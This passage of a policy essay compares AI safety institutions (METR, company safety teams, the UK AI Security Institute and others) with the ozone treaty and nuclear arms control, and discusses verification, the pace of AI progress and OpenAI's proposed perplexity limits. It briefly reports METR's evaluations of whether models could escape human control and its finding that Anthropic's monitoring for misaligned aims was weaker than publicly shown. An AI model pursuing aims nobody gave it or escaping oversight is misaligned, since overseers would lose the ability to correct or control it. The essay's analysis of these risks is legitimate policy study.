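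Its statement of 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within six days. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some had spent years working on AI safety, and others wanted AI development to go faster. People with such different aims can agree in criticising a company without agreeing on what it should do instead. No decision can yet be traced to the statement.

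### Safety teams inside companies

Company safety researchers have better access than any government tester. They can study a model months before anyone outside knows it exists, and can object before its release. But their employer sets their tasks, owns their results and can fire them. A chemist who studied CFCs for a company was in a similar position, but universities and NASA could do most of the same research without the company's help.

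OpenAI has reorganised its AI risk work before. In July 2023 it announced a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

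The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged remaining staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

The accounts differ on OpenAI's motive, but both could be right about some of the facts, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. The company writes such rules and judges whether an employee has broken them, so outsiders have little information to judge by. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people within the company,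 but it was not written for conversations with a private evaluator. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identifies.

Employees may have more influence when they leave. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports, citing Semafor's anonymous sources, that senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill in September 2026 that was "motivated largely" by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Influence inside a company is harder to establish. In April Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. Internal testers may well have persuaded the company to do this, but outsiders cannot tell how much their advice mattered compared with worries about lawsuits or reputation.

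### METR and its reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks without human help and whether they could escape human control. It started in 2022 as a project of another research group and became independent the next year. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts computing credits and free access to models.

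METR has influenced how companies write their safety policies. While it was part of its parent group, it promoted the idea that developers should set out in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023 and thanked the group for its help. The commitments that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 came from that policy, which shows that the company could reverse METR's influence on its own.

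On 20 October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", the technical term for this danger. Anthropic had shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

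On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR found that the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of data they cannot check. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible but also fits its commercial interest.

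METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests METR had some effect, but Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR could publish these criticisms because it does not depend on Anthropic's money, but it needs the company's permission to see the evidence, and Anthropic could refuse the next request without giving a reason. Financial auditors also rely on the companies they audit for documents, but many countries legally require large companies to have an auditor.

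### The three tests so far

No organisation founded in 2023 can pass a twenty-year test before 2043. The table therefore records early evidence and marks the cases where there is too little evidence to judge.

| Institution | Expertise | Independence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong, but too young to have replaced its founding generation | Reports faults in companies' models; no public dispute with ministers yet | Yes, on company safeguards |
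| CAISI | Real but small; too young to judge whether it lasts | Too young to judge | Yes, on at least one OpenAI product |
| EU AI Office | Too young to judge | Too young to judge | Some, through its code of practice |
| International AI Safety Report | Strong, mostly borrowed from universities | Too young to judge | Some, in British policy |
| UN scientific panel | Too young to judge | Too young to judge | Too young to judge |
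| Academic AI safety | Growing, but companies hire many of its researchers | Good for tenured professors; weaker for those who rely on a few donors | Yes, on company safeguards |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | Strong until the hiring freeze | Did not survive its conflict with its host | Indirect, through people and groups that moved on |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Long-lasting in AI research, less so in AI risk | Little tested on AI risk | None traceable on AI risk |
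| PauseAI | Mostly borrowed | Strong towards companies and governments | On politicians' statements; too young to judge beyond that |
| Center for AI Safety | Has its own researchers; too young to judge whether it lasts | Strong towards companies | On a bill that the governor vetoed |
| Company safety teams | Very strong | Weak, because the employer can dismiss them | Probable, but hard to see from outside |
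| METR | Strong; too young to judge whether it lasts | Criticises companies in public, but needs their permission to see evidence | Yes, on Anthropic's 2023 safety policy |

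## Whether the historical results carry over to AI

People who want an AI version of the Montreal Protocol or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often rely on an analogy. Written out in full, the case for copying old institutions is an argument with three premises:

1. The institutional form, and not only the problem, explains why some of the older work lasted and succeeded.
2. AI risk resembles the older risks in the respects that matter.
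3. People can build such institutions in time.

If all of these premises are true, people who work on AI risk should copy the institutional forms that lasted. If one is false, the advice becomes narrower, but the history is still useful. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a debate between people who welcome comparisons with nuclear arms control and people who think they distract from what is new about AI. Testing each premise separately is more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole analogy.

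### Was ozone just an easy problem?

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of an institution worth copying, but CFCs were unusually cheap to give up. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), reproduces US Environmental Protection Agency estimates from the late 1980s.

| EPA estimates | No controls | United States applies the treaty alone | All members apply the treaty |
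|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States, in 1985 dollars | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States, in 1985 dollars | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7 per cent | 10.4 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50 per cent | 49 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

On these figures, the treaty would give the United States benefits worth about 170 times its costs. Acting alone would still return about 65 times the cost, so the country had no reason to cheat. The benefits came from preventing skin cancers and cataracts. The EPA expected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, compared with about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half.

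Nobody can forecast deaths in 2165 with much confidence, and the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and its study helped settle the argument inside the Reagan administration. A rough worldwide estimate for 1987 to 2060 is less favourable, but still puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion.

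Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Governments used much the same form for both problems, a general convention followed by a protocol with targets, informed by scientific assessments. But prominent studies found that Kyoto would cost the United States more than the country would gain, and American politicians of both parties opposed it. Sunstein concludes that perceived national costs and benefits were the main reason one treaty succeeded and the other struggled. In a 2008 exchange about Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. His criticism of the numbers is fair, but it matters less for explaining what governments did, because officials at the time took such numbers seriously.

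The treaty looks more important in the EPA's ozone forecasts than in its cost estimates. The agency forecast that American action alone would have saved only one percentage point of the ozone layer by 2100, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. Low costs explain why the United States was willing to sign, but not how nearly 200 governments came to make the same cuts.

### What comparisons of many treaties found

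Ozone and climate are only two examples. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and four colleagues compared 14 international regimes (the rules and organisations governments use to manage a shared problem). Twelve were environmental, including the ozone treaty, and the other two dealt with satellite communications and nuclear non-proliferation. They split the regimes into parts and periods to get 44 cases, 37 of which they could use.

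The researchers used the case studies to score how much governments' behaviour had improved compared with what would probably have happened without the regime, and how close the result came to the best that governments could have achieved together. They also scored the problem's difficulty and the regime's capacity to deal with it. A problem could be hard because nobody understood it well, or because it was politically "malign", meaning that the arrangement of states' interests and power worked against a solution.

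In the main result of *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011), the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (95 per cent) when a high-capacity regime faced a well-understood problem that was not malign. They were 1 to 8 (11 per cent) when a low-capacity regime faced a malign and poorly understood problem.

This comparison changes both the problem and the institution, so it cannot separate their effects. Breitmeier and colleagues tried to separate them with a statistical model of 32 cases that held constant the problem's difficulty and the balance of power between governments that wanted action and those that did not. In that model, each step up the scale of institutional capacity multiplied the odds of solving the problem by about six (e^1.82, where 1.82 is the coefficient). The coefficient's standard error was 0.93,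 which gives a 95 per cent range for the multiplier from about 1, meaning no effect, to about 38. Institutions probably matter, but 32 cases are too few to show how much.

Circular reasoning is also a risk, because experts who knew that a treaty had succeeded may have rated its institutions more highly. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* also points out that the nature of a problem affects both the institution governments design and the results researchers measure. Governments may build strong institutions mainly for problems they already expect to solve.

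The most consistent finding is that a good understanding of the problem usually accompanies success. Breitmeier and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions that went with success, and good understanding was part of all but one. It was also part of every successful combination in a second database, which covers 23 regimes. Political malignity did much less harm when governments understood the problem well.

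These studies are a weaker guide to making institutions last. Breitmeier and colleagues' model predicted fairly well when a regime would become more effective, but it missed every case in which one became less effective.

### Did the treaty create its own substitutes?

Supporters of the treaty can reply that it made CFCs easy to replace. Sunstein believed that American manufacturers had already started moving to safe alternatives. If so, their patents should contain evidence of the move.

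Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tracked the 14 chemicals that scientists and industry experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Before the Montreal Protocol of 1987, few patents or scientific articles mentioned them, and the numbers were flat. The study compared them with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles rose by 500 per cent. A second method gave smaller increases, of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

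Patents on substitutes increased gradually after the treaty was signed, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had invented substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, we would expect them to have rushed to file patents immediately after the signing. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out whether they were toxic and make them work in thousands of machines.

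Public alarm over the ozone hole could also have driven the research. Dugoua tested this by looking at substitutes that consumers never encounter, and found that patents on them rose by about as much. This makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, though DuPont's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs could still have pushed its competitors to act. The published version of the paper (2025) reaches the same general conclusion, that the treaty increased research on alternatives.

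*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) also rejects the view that governments would have done the same without the treaty. But Dugoua concedes that the 1987 targets were modest and reflected what industry thought it could achieve. The treaty gave companies a reason to make the next cut cheaper, which made it easier for governments to agree to that cut. This is good evidence that an institution can make a manageable problem easier, but much weaker evidence that it can make an intractable problem manageable.

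The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) that the starting conditions for ozone were "unusually favorable", since the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell replacements, but that the treaty's design still made a huge difference. Members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, and the Multilateral Fund rewarded poorer countries for joining. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India had planned to increase its CFC production but joined in 1992 as its export market shrank and the treaty offered it money.

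The history of nuclear arms control also supports the claim that institutional form matters. SANE and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency worked on the same danger in the same country, but the agency, which had a founding law and a public budget, kept its staff together for much longer. Form seems to have had a large effect on how long the work continued. It had less effect on whether the work succeeded, which depended more on the problem.

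### How closely AI resembles the older risks

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Laboratory biosafety | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Strong on the cause by 1988 | Divided over missile defence | Little evidence on which precautions work | Divided over the size of the danger and what to do |
| What outsiders can measure | Gases in the air | Nuclear material and test explosions | Very little | Chips and performance on tests |
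| Who must cooperate | A few manufacturers, then nearly all governments | Nine nuclear-armed states and others that could join them | Many laboratories | A few leading developers, then many users and imitators |
| Value of the restricted thing | Modest | Very high for the military | High for science and medicine | Very high for business and the military |
| Where the experts work | Universities, agencies and industry | Mostly government laboratories | The laboratories themselves | Mostly companies |

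Of the three cases, biosafety is the most like AI, and ozone protection has little in common with it. In both AI and biosafety, techniques keep changing and there is no single quantity to count. But AI has far more military value than most laboratory biology, so governments have stronger reasons to resist limits on it.

**Agreement among experts.** If knowledge is as important as Breitmeier and colleagues found, the lack of expert agreement is the most damaging difference between AI and the historical cases. Experts can agree on what a model did in a test but still disagree about whether a more capable one would escape human control, and about whether companies should stop building such models. This disagreement may not be permanent, since forecasts of ozone loss changed sharply before scientists agreed on what was causing the ozone hole.

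Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history, that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. The group around Thomas Schelling is a reasonable example, but its members had a common policy aim, which AI safety researchers lack. Maas also argues that shared rules can slow the spread of a weapon once governments build those rules into institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits that argument fairly well, though alliances and threats also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

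Maas's last lesson is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that are bound to happen sometimes in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. A treaty that limited which countries had such systems would therefore leave some of the danger in place, just as limiting the number of laboratories would not prevent accidents in those that stayed open.

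Scientists detected the hidden CFC-11 factories because the gas blew across borders. A dangerous AI model leaves no such trace, so verification researchers have looked for something else to measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on computing power. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres, which are hard to hide.

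The paper borrows a distinction from the IAEA, whose inspectors check that a government's declaration is both correct and complete. For AI, a correct declaration would state truthfully what the declared chips had been used for. Inspectors could test this by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. A complete declaration would include every chip. Before 1991, the inspectors in Iraq had failed to establish completeness.

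Companies will also want to protect their secrets. Cryptography can prove that a particular calculation took place, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier cryptographic methods reveal the model's architecture, which developers guard closely. Fear of exposing trade secrets also helped prevent inspections for biological weapons, and AI companies have at least as much to protect as drug companies do.

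Even perfect inspections would show only how many chips there are, not how dangerous the models trained on them are. As researchers find more efficient methods, the same number of chips can produce a more capable model, so any limit on chips would have to fall over time. Governments did not have this problem with CFCs, because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whichever year it is released.

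Barrett suggested aluminium as a good candidate for a treaty of its own because production was concentrated, with twelve countries making 82 per cent of it and ten companies making more than half. By that standard the most advanced AI also looks like a good candidate, since only a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, can build it. But unlike a smelter, a model can be released for anyone to download, and then nobody can recall it.

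**Military and commercial value.** According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and then consider whether a limit is feasible. AI is a poor candidate for limits by this test because it promises advantages in many parts of warfare, while most of its uses don't horrify anyone. A summary from CNAS, a Washington research institute, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have many peaceful uses. Governments can ban one kind of weapon much more easily than a technology used so widely.

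The commercial difference is just as large. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell another refrigerant to the same customers. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell, because the abilities customers pay for, such as writing software without help, are often the ones that worry safety researchers. Companies can add safeguards, but they would still be selling the same product.

Montreal's trade ban would be hard to copy too. The treaty's drafters also wanted to ban products made using CFCs but no longer containing any, and experts found that this was not feasible. Governments could stop selling chips to countries outside an AI agreement, but they could not easily tell whether someone had used a forbidden model to design a drug or write a program.

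Ozone scientists at NASA and universities could contradict the chemical industry with their own measurements. Independent scientists may find this harder in AI, because AI companies employ a large share of the field's researchers and control access to the best models. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel also relied on industry experts, but rivalry between their employers helped keep them honest. AI companies compete fiercely too, so the same check might work among them, except on questions where they all want the same answer.

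### Whether there is enough time

The Montreal Protocol's four-year cycle of scientific assessments suits a slow-moving problem, but AI changes much faster. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

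At one doubling every 3.6 months, a four-year ozone assessment cycle would contain about 13.3 doublings, or roughly a 10,000-fold increase.

| Time between reports | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| One year | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Three months | 0.8 | About 1.8 times |

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If this grew 10,000-fold, they could finish jobs that would take one person well over a century. This is not a forecast, because a trend this steep may not last four years and the tasks are mostly in software. But institutions would face the same problem even if progress were much slower. At half the speed, the time horizon would still grow about a hundredfold in the four years between ozone-style assessments.

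An annual report would be out of date by a factor of ten by the time the next one appeared. This is a reason to test individual models as companies produce them, as the British institute does, and to use annual reports for questions that change more slowly.

Institutions also differ in how long they take to set up. NIH created its advisory committee on genetic engineering within three months of the biologists' public warning, and Britain had a working AI testing institute within months of announcing it. Treaties take longer. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and the IAEA came 12 years after Hiroshima.

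Some of the work on an AI treaty will be slow even if governments agree quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges starting early on verification tools because parts of the work need "serial time", meaning that the steps must happen one after another. For example, engineers must design a secure chip before a factory can make it, and other people then need time to try to break its security. The report also suggests that working tools could make governments more willing to negotiate, as has happened before. Verification research is therefore worth funding before any government has promised to use it.

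Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would object to measuring the available time in doublings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

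METR's measurements give this view only partial support. The time horizons come mainly from tasks that a computer can score, but METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The argument also fits some dangers better than others. Mass unemployment would depend on how quickly employers reorganised their work, whereas a criminal could use a model to break into a power company without anyone reorganising anything. Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of this kind of danger.

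The time available therefore depends on the harm. Slow institutions may be good enough for changes that spread through workplaces and schools, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and a more resilient society. For sudden misuse or loss of control, an institution that takes ten years to negotiate probably comes too late, unless something faster limits the danger in the meantime.

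### Proposals to copy the IPCC, the IAEA and Montreal

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel now do much of what they wanted. Their proposal relies mainly on the premise that an institution's form explains its success, because it assumes a respected panel will move governments to act.

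The IPCC's record counts against that assumption, because agreement on climate science did not produce agreement on policy. Grundmann describes the failed climate talks at The Hague in 2000, where the United States and the European Union mostly accepted that climate change was real but argued over whether countries could meet their targets by trading emission permits and planting forests. A panel on AI could similarly establish that a danger exists without bringing governments closer to agreeing on who should give up what.

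The panel model depends less on the other premises. Governments can set up a panel quickly, and it can publish before experts agree on everything. But it would have to work faster than the IPCC, whose pace of six assessments between 1990 and 2023 would be useless for AI.

*Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an AI version of the IAEA that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict how companies used the results. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of a similar agency the next month.

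The plan for an AI inspection agency relies heavily on AI resembling the older risks. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, but for AI the best available substitute is counting chips. The plan also needs time to set up the agency and train its inspectors, and the United States and China would have to admit foreigners to some of their most valuable buildings. The IAEA's inspections mostly apply to countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the two leading powers. That is closer to what New START attempted, and its inspections stopped after nine years.

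A body modelled on Montreal's technology panel would have a narrower job. Engineers from competing companies, universities and governments would meet each year to report which safeguards were feasible and which excuses for not using them were false. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), several of whom were closely involved in the ozone treaty, call its strategy "start and strengthen" in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*. Governments began with limits they could accept and tightened them as the panels reported progress.

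This model depends on all three premises, but it relies less on resemblance and time than the IAEA model does, because a panel can start with imperfect measurements. The panel would have no treaty parties to advise, but the EU's AI Office could use its findings now, and other regulators might join later.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

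The proposal avoids some of the delay of a treaty because companies could begin without waiting for governments. But it relies heavily on the premise that AI resembles the ozone case, since it needs a quantity everyone can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and at one in four it is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would presumably set the lowest perplexity a model could have.

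On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also objected that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

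The objections are persuasive because text prediction is only part of how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out a long project without making it better at guessing the next word. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead. It could also game the test more directly by training a model to do badly on the kinds of text the test used. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but researchers at other companies can check these points themselves.

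A better measure would not solve the problem of enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a treaty must attract enough countries, make them comply and require large changes, all at once. Kyoto failed on each count. Canada, for example, promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent but was 30 per cent above its target by 2005, and had no reason to fear a penalty. Barrett also describes several leaders, starting with Margaret Thatcher, who offered to limit emissions if other countries did the same. None of these offers worked, because nobody could enforce the bargain. AI companies that promise to respect a limit if their rivals do would be making the same kind of offer.

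The history of CFC substitutes suggests another problem with Pachocki's measure. Limits on CFCs led manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which warm the climate, and a limit on perplexity could similarly lead companies to switch from one source of dangerous abilities to another. The Montreal Protocol's members had expert panels to advise them, but still took until 2016 to agree to limit HFCs.
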